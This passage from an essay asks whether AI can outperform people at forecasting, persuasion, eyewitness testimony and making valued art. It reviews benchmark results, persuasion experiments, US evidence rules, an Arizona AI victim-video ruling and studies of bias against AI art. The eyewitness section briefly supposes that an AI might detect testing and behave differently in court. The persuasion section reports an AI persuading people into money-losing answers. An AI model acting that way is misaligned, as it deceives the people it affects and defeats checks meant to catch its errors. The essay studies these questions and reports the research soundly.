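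The institute tested whether each leading system differed from the superforecasters by more than luck would explain. The *p*-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. The values for the leading systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Seventeen AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard that uses only dataset questions, but the institute thinks these questions may favour machines because they involve looking up a lot of data.

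Superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answer different questions today. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters, objects mainly to this indirect comparison. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, he points out that the newer models and the superforecasters had no questions in common, and calls for a contest with the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they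 normally work in teams and update their forecasts together. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams, so this baseline doesn't fully test it.

It is also unclear how much forecasting the machines did themselves. On market questions they can see the current market price, which already combines many people's judgment. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. An August 2026 analysis, *the copier line*, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. The prices may be close to the limit set by chance, or the systems may follow them too closely to show whether better forecasts are possible.

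A single event reveals little about who forecasts best, as Good Judgment's own favourite example shows. Before the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates in September 2025, its superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and an AI system that the *Financial Times* tested was at times below 90%. If the market said 92% and the AI 88%, their Brier scores were 0.0064 and 0.0144, while the superforecasters scored a perfect zero. But if the true chance was 92%, the market had made the best forecast of the three and scored worse than the superforecasters only because the likely outcome occurred.

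Metaculus runs a contest closer to the one Hatch wants. Its professional forecasters ("Pros", a different group from Good Judgment's superforecasters) and AI bots answer the same new questions, and the bots cannot see the Pros' answers. For the main comparison, Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten Pros and, separately, those of ten bots picked by their results on other questions. In the table, zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

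| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots did not gain on the Pros in the first year, but then most of the gap disappeared. In spring 2026 the teams shared 99 questions. According to Metaculus, the Pros did better on 64% of them, but the bots won by larger margins. The 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −4.87 to 2.37 points a question, so a team would need a lead of about 3.6 points a question on a set like this for the result to be significant. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a *p*-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. Four of the ten Pros still finished ahead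 of every bot that summer, though, down from nine in the spring.

The results that made the news came from the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. In summer 2025, a bot from the company Mantic came eighth out of 549, the first bot to reach the top ten, according to a news report in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from another company, Preseen, came third. On August 20, during the summer 2026 contest, a bot named laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). When the contest ended in September, AI systems took the top two places. No AI had won before (AFP, October 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*).

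A Cup has only about 50 or 60 questions, and most entrants are amateurs, so luck matters a lot. Preseen's bot had fallen to about fortieth by the middle of the summer contest. The blogger Scott Alexander, who also works with the AI Futures Project, reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that Metaculus forecasters early that summer put the chance of a bot winning at 15%. A bot did win, which gave that forecast a terrible Brier score of 0.7225. The forecast may still have been reasonable, since events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven.

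Together, these results make it likely that the best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better. If people were already near the limit and AI had just reached it, the two would forecast about equally well.

The comparison changes if speed and cost count, as it did for the clerk copying figures into a ledger. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast of whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and got 7% in five minutes. A second AI system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on the wording. Hiring a team of superforecasters for the same job can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. An AI that only matches people on each question can still do much better than they can at answering 500 questions within a week. Many users would pay for that,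 but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about a different task.

### A plateau or continued improvement

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander describes how AI's progress would differ under the two views. If people are already near the limit, AI will level off at or slightly above the best human scores. If they aren't, it will keep improving until it is far ahead. He gives the second outcome about a 70% chance. In July 2026 he applied this test to Narayanan and Kapoor by name, saying that we should have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

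The case for a plateau comes from Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of sports results and cinema takings. In that study, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films, which suggests that most of what remained was chance. Alexander replies that sport is an unusually bad guide, because leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched. In the sports data, the market's Brier score was 0.04 better than the score from guessing 50% on every game. On Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, the Pros beat the same guess by 0.13. They score about 0.12 instead of 0.25, so chance can account for no more than 0.12 of the score.

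Alexander makes three rough estimates of how much of that 0.12 a better forecaster could remove. Each assumes that AI's eventual lead over people will match some earlier advance, such as the progress of chess programs since they first beat the world champion. He estimates that the best possible AI would give an average probability of 54%, 56% or 62% to events that will happen but that markets price at 50%. If the AI is well calibrated, its Brier score on markets priced at 50% would be 0.23, 0.22 or 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the market.

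The arithmetic behind the estimates is loose, as he says himself, but they are a useful guide to the size of the gap. In October 2025, superforecasters led the best AI by 0.02, and people on both sides of the argument treated that as a real difference in skill. Even the lowest estimate would put AI ahead by about that much on evenly balanced questions, and it would be odd to call the same gap negligible because a machine was ahead.

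Continued improvement would refute the prediction, but a plateau would be harder to interpret. AI might stop improving because it had reached the limit, because it had learned to follow market prices and human forecasts too closely, or because its developers had run out of good training questions. The bots' gain from −1.25 to −0.26 between spring and summer 2026 is too small to distinguish from no change, and two seasons are too few to show a plateau. A fair test would need many more shared questions and would have to hide market prices from the bots.

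Some current forecasting errors are probably not due to chance. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI solved one in September. One such surprise proves little. But chance would push results above and below the forecasts about equally often, so a run of errors in the same direction suggests a mistake that a better forecaster could correct. Some experts Alexander consulted do not agree that this pattern exists, and nobody has shown a similar one in geopolitics, the subject of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

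### Persuading people against their own interests

Narayanan and Kapoor's second example, persuasion, has no equivalent of *p*(1 − *p*). A persuader is limited by how firmly people resist, and nobody knows how many of them the best possible argument would win over. Narayanan and Kapoor stress self-interest because people can change a stated opinion without giving anything up. In one evaluation of AI models that they criticise, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others were asked to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any persuasion. AI has since done well in stronger tests. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found that when GPT-4 had some personal information about the other debater, it was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-on-one debates where one side did better. Schoenegger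 and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, came closer to testing the prediction by paying people for correct quiz answers. An AI model persuaded people to give wrong answers, and so lose money, more often than human persuaders who were paid to succeed.

That result counts against the prediction, but the human persuaders were ordinary participants, not trained negotiators or professional fraudsters, and the sums were small. The people who lost money also thought they were choosing the right answer, and persuading someone to make a sacrifice knowingly may be much harder. By 2026, critics of the prediction were also citing suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. Those deaths suggest that a chatbot can contribute to terrible harm, but they don't show whether it is more persuasive than a manipulative person given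 the same hours of private conversation. A fair comparison would require researchers to persuade people to seriously harm themselves, which no ethics committee should approve, so the prediction may stay untested in the most serious cases.

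## Eyewitness testimony: a task that requires having been there

Eyewitnesses misjudge speeds and mix up the order of events, so their accuracy is far from any limit, unlike that of human forecasters, who may be close to the limit that chance sets. It is unclear whether a machine could do what an eyewitness does at all.

Suppose a woman waiting at a pedestrian crossing sees a van hit a cyclist. Six months later she tells a court that the van drove through a red light. Her testimony gives the court information that is causally linked to the event, because it comes from her memory of seeing the signal. If the light had been green, she would probably have told a different story. She is also answerable for her account. She has sworn to tell the truth, the van driver's lawyer can question her, and a prosecutor can charge her with perjury if she lied.

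Other sources give the court only some of this. An engineer who works out the van's speed from skid marks supplies information but didn't see the collision. A dashboard camera has a causal link to the collision, but no lawyer can question the camera. A friend who truthfully repeats what the woman told him answers for his own words, but his only link to the collision is through her. An AI could supply information, and with a camera it could have the causal link. It is much less clear whether an AI could answer for an account, or how much it would matter if it couldn't.

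### Two views of why we believe a witness

The philosopher Peter Graham gives an everyday example of testimony in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Sang-Hee says the store closes early tonight, and the listener believes her and changes plans. Why is her saying so a good reason to believe it?

One answer is that testimony is evidence like any other. Her words are a sign that the store closes early, just as a wet pavement is a sign of rain, and the strength of the sign depends on how often she says such things when they are true and when they are false. For the witness at the crossing, Bayes' rule gives

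*P*(red | "red") / *P*(green | "red") = [*P*(red) / *P*(green)] × [*P*("red" | red) / *P*("red" | green)],

where "red" in quotation marks means that she says the light was red. Suppose that the other evidence makes red and green equally likely, and that she gets the colour right nine times out of ten. Her word then makes the odds 9 to 1 that the light was red, a probability of 90%. A camera system that is right 99 times out of 100 would make them 99 to 1.

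The formula does not depend on whether the source is human. On this view, an AI can testify if its statements indicate the facts reliably enough, and the more reliable source is the better witness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* is compatible with this view because it deals mainly with testimony in general rather than human testimony in particular.

The formula also gives a reason to keep calling human witnesses. If the woman and the camera make their mistakes independently and both indicate red, the odds become 9 × 99 = 891 to 1, and the chance of error falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 900. But replacing her with a second camera, as good as the first and with independent faults, would reduce it to about 1 in 10,000. She is useful here because she is a separate source, and a machine can be one too.

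In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Richard Moran defends a different answer, which philosophers call the assurance view. He develops Angus Ross's idea that a speaker who tells us something gives us a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence. Her statement is a reason to believe because she openly takes responsibility for its truth. We believe *her*, and not only what she says. If someone later challenges our belief, we can refer them to her, and she owes them an answer.

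A photograph works differently from testimony. Boyer (2019), in *La parole donnée*, a review of Moran's later book on testimony, uses the 1966 film *Blow-Up*, in which a photographer enlarges a picture and discovers that he has photographed a murder without noticing. In court, the enlargement could prove by itself that somebody killed a man in the park, even if the photographer refused to vouch for anything.

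The obvious weakness of the assurance view is that liars give assurances too. Putriningrum argues in *The Importance of Sincerity* that an assurance is a weak reason by itself, because even a sincere speaker may not reveal what they are really committed to. A defender of Moran can reply that an assurance is a good reason only if the speaker is honest and in a position to know. This seems right, but a defender who says it concedes a good deal to the evidence view. If a woman sincerely swore to the colour of a light she had never seen, the court would learn nothing about the light from her assurance.

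Whether an AI could testify in Moran's sense depends on whether it can take responsibility for what it says. *AI Assertion*, by Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, addresses the closely related question of whether an AI can assert anything. It argues that a system can do so only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and those it deals with can sanction it. A language model trained only to predict text doesn't meet the first condition. Further training for accuracy may change that, but the model still doesn't meet the second. Developers can retrain a model that makes false statements, but this is more like repair than punishment. A person can also use an AI to make an assertion on their behalf, and the person is then responsible for it.

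Neither of their requirements explicitly restricts testimony to humans. A future system that owned money, or cared whether people kept trusting it, might have enough to lose for a sanction to work. On the assurance view, present AI systems probably can't testify, but the reason is their place in our social practices, not a lack of intelligence.

### What the law requires of a witness

The US Federal Rules of Evidence have separate rules for the witness's causal link to the event and for making the witness answer for the account. Rule 602 lets ordinary witnesses testify only about matters they have personal knowledge of, so the woman may describe the collision and her friend may not. Expert witnesses are exempt, which is why the engineer may testify about skid marks. Rule 603 requires witnesses to swear or affirm that they will testify truthfully, in a form designed to impress that duty on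 their conscience. Cross-examination then lets the other side test what the witness saw, remembers and means, and whether they are lying.

Rule 601 is the only one of these rules that specifies who can be a witness, and it makes "every person" competent unless another rule provides otherwise. Courts do not swear in software as a witness, but Congress could change that even if the technology did not improve.

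The law is often just as strict about replacing one human with another. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a forensic expert told a jury about a drug test by relying on another analyst's statements. According to Furman (2026) in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the Supreme Court found that passing on an absent analyst's testimony in this way violates the defendant's right to confront witnesses. The expert was qualified and under oath, but could not vouch for work that someone else had done.

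Machines already supply a lot of evidence without being witnesses. A party can introduce footage or a printout as an exhibit and authenticate it under Rule 901(b)(9) by showing that the system that made it produces accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes an official memo that criticised this rule for confusing whether an exhibit is genuine with whether it is reliable. For example, a printout from a faulty machine can be genuine and unaltered but still contain errors.

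Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that courts often have to trust a machine's output much as they trust a person's word. Lawyers distrust second-hand human statements because the original speaker may have lied, misperceived, misremembered or spoken ambiguously, and cannot be questioned in court. Machines have similar faults, since a programmer can build in a falsehood, a system can analyse its data badly, and an output can be ambiguous. Roth proposes remedies that suit machines better than an oath would, including giving the other side access to the software before trial, testing it, and disclosing any earlier outputs that conflict with the one used in court.

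Roth also influenced the drafting of proposed Rule 707, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. When an expert witness relies on an AI system, Rule 702 already requires the expert's methods to be reliable. But it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies when a police officer who merely "pressed the button" on a facial-recognition program tells the jury what it produced. Rule 707 would require the party offering such output to meet the same standards. The latest draft adds that the party would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system works. Convincing test results could replace the expert only in exceptional circumstances.

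Even if it passed, Rule 707 would not make an AI a witness. It would cover only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, so it would not affect who may testify to seeing a collision. The advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a first draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer. On May 7, 2026, the committee revised the draft but declined to advance it, and decided to consult experts that fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

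### The video of Christopher Pelkey

An Arizona court has had to decide how to handle an AI speaking for a man who had been killed. In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, after Pelkey got out of his truck at a red light and walked towards Horcasitas's car. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter in 2025. This was his second trial, because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone before the first.

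At the sentencing on May 1, 2025, Judge Todd Lang had nearly 50 written statements about Pelkey and heard ten people speak (Martinson, 2025, *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*). The family then played a video in which an AI-made likeness of Pelkey addressed the court. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had wanted to write her own statement but got stuck. She told NPR that she kept hearing in her head what her brother would say (OPB, 2025, *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses*). AI supplied the face and voice, but Gault (2026) reports in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* that Wales wrote every word.

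The likeness first said that it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". It told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness and that in another life the two men could have been friends.

"I loved that AI," Lang said. He said it felt genuine and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" matched the character others had described. He also told the family that they had "allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it", according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025). So he knew he was hearing the family's view, but by calling the forgiveness "obvious" he treated that view as a fact about Pelkey, who had said nothing about his killer. Lang then imposed 10.5 years, the longest sentence available. Prosecutors had asked for nine and the defence for seven.

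Horcasitas appealed. The state argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother, believed he would have said these things, and had written a script consistent with something he wrote himself. It also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the judges' main reason, that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between the family's belief about what Pelkey would have said and Pelkey's own voice. The judges thought no disclaimer could fix this.

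The judges admitted they could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence. Its effect is hard to judge, since Lang heard a message of forgiveness and then imposed 18 months more than the prosecutors wanted. But the judges had no doubt that the video played some part, and they found the sentencing fundamentally unfair. Horcasitas must now be sentenced again. Wales says she is prepared to read the same script aloud herself at the new hearing.

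A victim impact statement differs from eyewitness testimony. It is partly an account of what a loss is like, Arizona lets victims give one in any digital format, and no jury saw this one. But the ruling distinguishes between the things a court gets from a witness. The information in the script may well be accurate, and Wales can give it in her own voice, because the judge will then know that it is her belief and that she answers for it. The court also allowed the real footage of Pelkey in the video (Brown, 2026, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*). That footage had a causal link to Pelkey, which the synthetic speech lacked, although it looked and sounded as if it had one.

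An actor made up to look like Pelkey and reading the same script would have misled the judge in much the same way. The case is therefore weak evidence that only humans can testify, and better evidence that courts want an account to come from the person who appears to be giving it.

### Being there and being human

Having been there and being human are two different conditions for an eyewitness, and the table separates them for the collision between the van and the cyclist. Someone could still argue that no AI will ever outperform people at eyewitness testimony because a court wants to hear from a person who saw what happened, but that reason combines the two conditions.

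| | Link to the collision | Can swear an oath and face cross-examination? | What a US federal court could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman at the crossing | Direct | Yes | Her account of what she saw |
| A retired judge who was at home | None | Yes | Nothing about what happened |
| An AI running a camera at the crossing | Direct | No | The footage, and perhaps the AI's analysis |
| An AI that reads the case file later | Through the file | No | Perhaps its analysis |

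The retired judge is as human as the woman at the crossing, and may have a superb memory and a spotless reputation, but cannot testify about the collision. Neither can anyone else who wasn't there. An AI's absence is no more a sign of inability than theirs is.

A fair test of ability would give the AI and the woman the same opportunity to observe the event. Suppose the AI has footage from the camera at the crossing, which takes 30 frames a second. The van covered the 12 metres between two painted lines in 24 frames, or 0.8 seconds, so it was travelling at 15 metres a second, or 54 km/h. Even if the AI miscounted by one frame, the speed was between about 52 and 56 km/h, which is over a limit of 50. The woman might be able to say that the van was going fast. She might also remember something outside the camera's view, such as the driver looking down at a phone, but another camera could have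 recorded that too.

An AI built next year cannot have heard a conversation that took place in 1975, and neither can anyone born since. If two people who were in the room are still alive, only they can testify about it. Crimes also happen in places where people rightly keep out cameras, such as bedrooms and changing rooms. In all these cases people have information that a machine lacks and cannot recover by reasoning harder. A machine might be good at interviewing everyone who was present and working out what probably happened from their conflicting accounts, but it would be acting as an investigator, not a witness.

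Apart from position, the remaining difference is that the woman can answer for her account, partly by facing questions. According to Furman's report, lawyers cannot cross-examine an AI process. That is clearly true of a program that outputs only a name and a score, but less clearly true of a conversational model, which can answer questions for as long as a lawyer asks them. The model's answers may not reveal how it reached its conclusion, but people are also poor at explaining how they recognised a face.

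A lawyer can also test a machine in ways that would be impossible with a human witness. The defence could run the same footage through a hundred fresh copies of the AI, change the colour of the van, or move the cyclist, and see whether the conclusion changes. The committee's notes on Rule 707 recommend similar checks, such as whether a court can reproduce the output and whether independent evaluators have tested the system. Such tests are probably better than cross-examination at finding honest mistakes. They may be less effective at exposing deliberate deception if a system can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently in court.

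Punishment is harder to replace. A witness who lies risks prison, and that threat is part of what gives an oath its force. A court cannot imprison a program, and if it fined the developer, the developer would be the one answering for the statement. In practice, it is often enough for a person to answer for the machine. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify that a system produced a record accurately without having seen the events it recorded. A technician may answer for the camera, and a driver could go to prison because of footage of a collision that no human saw happen. Nobody then answers for the observation itself, as the woman does for hers.

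On the evidence view, that loss matters only if it makes mistakes or lies harder to detect, and better testing could make up for it. On the assurance view, the court has lost a kind of reason that testing cannot supply. A defendant may feel the loss too, since being accused by someone who will look at them and take questions is different from being shown a recording.

But even responsibility gives people little advantage. A witness either stands by an account or doesn't, with little in between, and an honest, careful witness already does so about as fully as anyone could. If a legislature one day let an AI swear an oath, and the AI had enough to lose for the oath to mean something, it could at best match such a witness on responsibility. It could still be far more accurate, and so give better testimony overall. Anyone who claims that no AI could ever outperform an eyewitness would have to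 show that only humans can take responsibility in the relevant sense, and that courts should value this above getting the facts right.

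## Original works of art: objects valued for who made them

Art buyers care about how a picture came to exist. In 1937 a buyer bought *The Disciples at Emmaus*, believing it was a lost Vermeer. *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) gives the price as £1.8 million, presumably in modern money. The picture was actually painted by Han van Meegeren, a Dutch forger. Its value plummeted when the forgery was revealed, even though it looked the same as before.

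An AI could end up in Van Meegeren's position without deceiving anybody. Its pictures might be as good as any person's in every way a viewer can see, and people might still pay less for them. Whether the AI would then count as failing to outperform people depends on what Van Meegeren's fake Vermeer lacked.

### What a forgery lacks

In the 1965 essay *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?*, the philosopher Alfred Lessing argued that aesthetic value depends on how a picture looks, so Van Meegeren's picture was as beautiful after people discovered the forgery as before. Lessing thought its real fault was a lack of originality. Vermeer had worked out a new way of painting in the seventeenth century, and Van Meegeren imitated it nearly three hundred years later. This is a fact about the history of art that nobody can learn just by looking at the canvas.

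Nelson Goodman was less sure that an original and a copy would keep looking the same. In *Languages of Art* (1968), he pointed out that a museum visitor who cannot tell them apart has a reason to compare them closely once told which is which, and may with practice come to see a difference. Van Meegeren's forgeries became much easier to spot once scholars had a group of them to compare with real Vermeers.

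Goodman also distinguished "autographic" arts, in which an object's history decides whether it is genuine, from "allographic" arts, in which it doesn't. Painting is autographic, so even an exact copy of a Vermeer is not a Vermeer. Literature and written music are allographic, so a child who correctly copies out a Shakespeare sonnet has the real sonnet. The distinction still leaves origin relevant to writing, because people can fake a poem by writing a new one and passing it off as Shakespeare's. An AI's poem published under a person's name would be the same kind of fake.

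Denis Dutton argued, against Lessing, that every work of art is something a person achieved under particular conditions, and that judging a painting is partly like judging a performance. A listener may marvel at a pianist's speed on a recording, then learn that an engineer sped up the tape. The recording sounds the same, but the pianist never played that fast. On this view, people are right to think less of a forgery, because the forger misrepresented the achievement.

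Walter Benjamin argued in a 1930s essay on art and mechanical reproduction that an original has an "aura", which comes from the object's unique presence in one place and its history there. Reproductions do not share that history. A photographer can make any number of prints from one negative, so Benjamin thought it senseless to ask which is authentic. The same seems true of copies of an image file from an AI model.

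None of this yet shows a preference for humans, since Van Meegeren and Vermeer were both human. Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* tells a story with the same limitation. A New York vendor offered canvases by the graffiti artist Banksy without revealing who had painted them. The first sale took four hours, and two canvases went for $30 each. On the art market each was worth at least $150,000, or 5,000 times as much. But that premium is for work by Banksy in particular, because an unknown human who had painted the same canvases could have expected about $30 each for them, with or without a signature.

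Famous originals therefore show how much people will pay for work by one particular person, which nearly everybody alive, like a machine, is unable to supply. To find out whether AI work is valued less merely because a human didn't make it, we need cases where the human maker has no special reputation.

### Copies, touch and single prints

In five experiments reported in *Art and authenticity* (2012), the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom tested two explanations of why originals are worth more than duplicates. One is that people value the creative performance, an idea that, according to the artists' organisation a-n, Newman takes from Dutton. The other is contagion, the feeling that an object carries something of the person who touched it. Contagion also helps explain why fans collect a rock star's old belongings.

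In one experiment, 180 people estimated the value of two unfamiliar paintings of the same covered bridge. Half of them read that two artists had painted the scene independently, and the other half read that one artist had copied the other's painting. The first group tended to value the paintings about equally, while the second group valued the copy especially low and the original especially high. Both groups saw the same two pictures and believed that only one of each existed, so the difference comes from the story of who had the idea, not from appearance or rarity.

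Another experiment tested contagion. As Jarrett describes it, 256 people read about either a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture, working either by hand or with machinery. Handwork raised the value of the sculpture a lot, and even more if the sculptor made only one, but it made far less difference to the value of the furniture.

If people mainly dislike copying, an AI that thinks of something new could avoid the discount. If they want the artist's touch, the discount would apply to anything an AI makes, and also to work that a human sculptor leaves to machines. *The Vanity of Small Differences*, a philosophical paper on originals, argues that this kind of contagion can have a proper place in judging art even if it began as magical thinking. The participants were estimating the value of objects in made-up stories, and nobody had to pay.

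The economist Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for physical art prints, varying how much of a role they said AI had played and whether there was one copy or many. Imas's *What will be scarce?* reports that being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-made one. Imas and Kristof Madarasz had already found that people would pay about twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others could not have it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. AI involvement seems to weaken this desire for exclusivity because people feel that a machine could always make another copy, whatever the seller promises.

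Suppose bidders would pay $100 for either print when there are many copies. They would then pay $144 for a unique human-made print and $121 for a unique AI-made one, which is 16% less. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because the two percentages measure what exclusivity adds and not what people bid for the ordinary prints to begin with. The explanation also suggests a way round the discount. If buyers fear another copy, an owner who could prove that the AI would never make one might recover some of the lost value. (Imas uses the study in a wider argument about the relational sector, goods and services whose value lies partly in a human providing them.)

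### Failing to tell, and caring once told

People cannot reliably tell AI work from human work, and they think less of a work once they learn that an AI made it. People who write about AI art often confuse these two findings, but either could be true without the other. The buyer of the false Vermeer cared a great deal about who had painted it but couldn't tell that it was a fake. Most people don't care whether a shopping list is handwritten or printed, even though they can tell the difference.

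The best-known figure for the first finding comes from the streaming company Deezer (2025), which announced that 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries could not tell fully AI-generated music from human music. Participants heard two AI clips and one human clip, according to Oman Observer's *Humans can no longer tell AI music from the real thing* (2025). If passing meant classifying all three correctly, someone tossing a coin for each clip would pass 12.5% of the time. A 3% pass rate would then mean that the clips had misled people, not just left them unsure.

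A more careful test found that listeners could sometimes tell AI songs from human ones. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played pairs of songs to volunteers and paid participants, and kept the answers of 308 who recognised Beethoven's Fifth in a final check and had heard none of the other songs before. When the songs were paired at random, listeners picked out the AI song 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. When the two songs closely resembled each other, they were right 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs had lyrics. People who had played an instrument for over ten years also did better. Goodman would have expected roughly this, since close comparison and practice both helped listeners hear a difference.

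People are a little better than chance at telling AI pictures from human ones. In 2024 Scott Alexander asked readers to sort 50 pictures, 26 by AI and 24 by human artists, after screening out AI images with obvious faults such as malformed hands. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people, who got about 61% right on average. Respondents also named a favourite picture. They believed a human had made it 77% of the time, while 55% of other respondents believed this about the same pictures.

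Even among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made piece as their favourite, and 80% of those who did thought a human had made it. Music listeners have made the same mistake. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 94% of the people who heard unlabelled calm music and preferred the AI's piece believed a human had composed it.

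People may enjoy a work more because they believe a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person did. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed a poetry experiment in which 230 readers rated each poem before guessing its author. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to credit a human. The order of the questions fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first, because readers could have formed a suspicion about the author while reading.

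Labels make the second finding easier to study, because researchers can change what people believe about a work without changing the work. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the story in 30 of them. The researchers then asked 556 people and 13 AI models which version better matched each style. Some judges saw no labels, some saw true ones, and some saw swapped ones.

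| Labels | People who chose the AI's version | AI judges that chose the AI's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, people slightly preferred the AI's versions. With true labels, they chose the AI's versions 47.8% of the time, which removed that lead but is too close to half to show a preference for Queneau. The gap between true and swapped labels was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the AI judges. The question was only which passage fitted a style better, so the author's identity should not have mattered. The labels therefore produced an error of judgment as well as any preference for human work. Some of the effect on people may have been due to Queneau's fame, since the human label named him. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the experiment with plainer labels, but they tested only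 AI judges.

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans avoided most of this problem by crediting the versions presented as human to "a poet" or "a participant in a prior study". *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports their 16 experiments with 27,491 people. In the first, 1,342 people each read one poem by ChatGPT, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a poet, and rated its quality, its creativity and how much they enjoyed it. Across the experiments, learning of AI involvement lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Describing the AI in more human terms or presenting the work as a collaboration didn't reliably reduce the drop.

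With an effect of that size, readers who would rate a story 5 out of 7 as a person's work would rate it about 4.7 as an AI's. An AI would make up the difference if readers found its writing 7% better, which is a small obstacle for a system that is supposed to outperform everyone significantly.

One later study found no reliable penalty for the AI label. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two very short stories by Anthropic's Claude, labelled as the work of Claude or of "J. Taylor", or unlabelled. On a seven-point scale, the stories scored 4.72 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label. This 4% drop is not far from the average in the larger series, but the study was too small to detect an effect of that size. Unlabelled stories scored lowest, at 4.37, which a simple penalty for AI doesn't explain.

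### Copyright and the human author

Under American copyright law, it doesn't matter whether people can tell AI-made art from human-made art. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied But One Thing Is Cert-ain* recounts that Thaler named an AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as the sole author and claimed only to own the copyright. The US Copyright Office refused the application because no human had created the picture.

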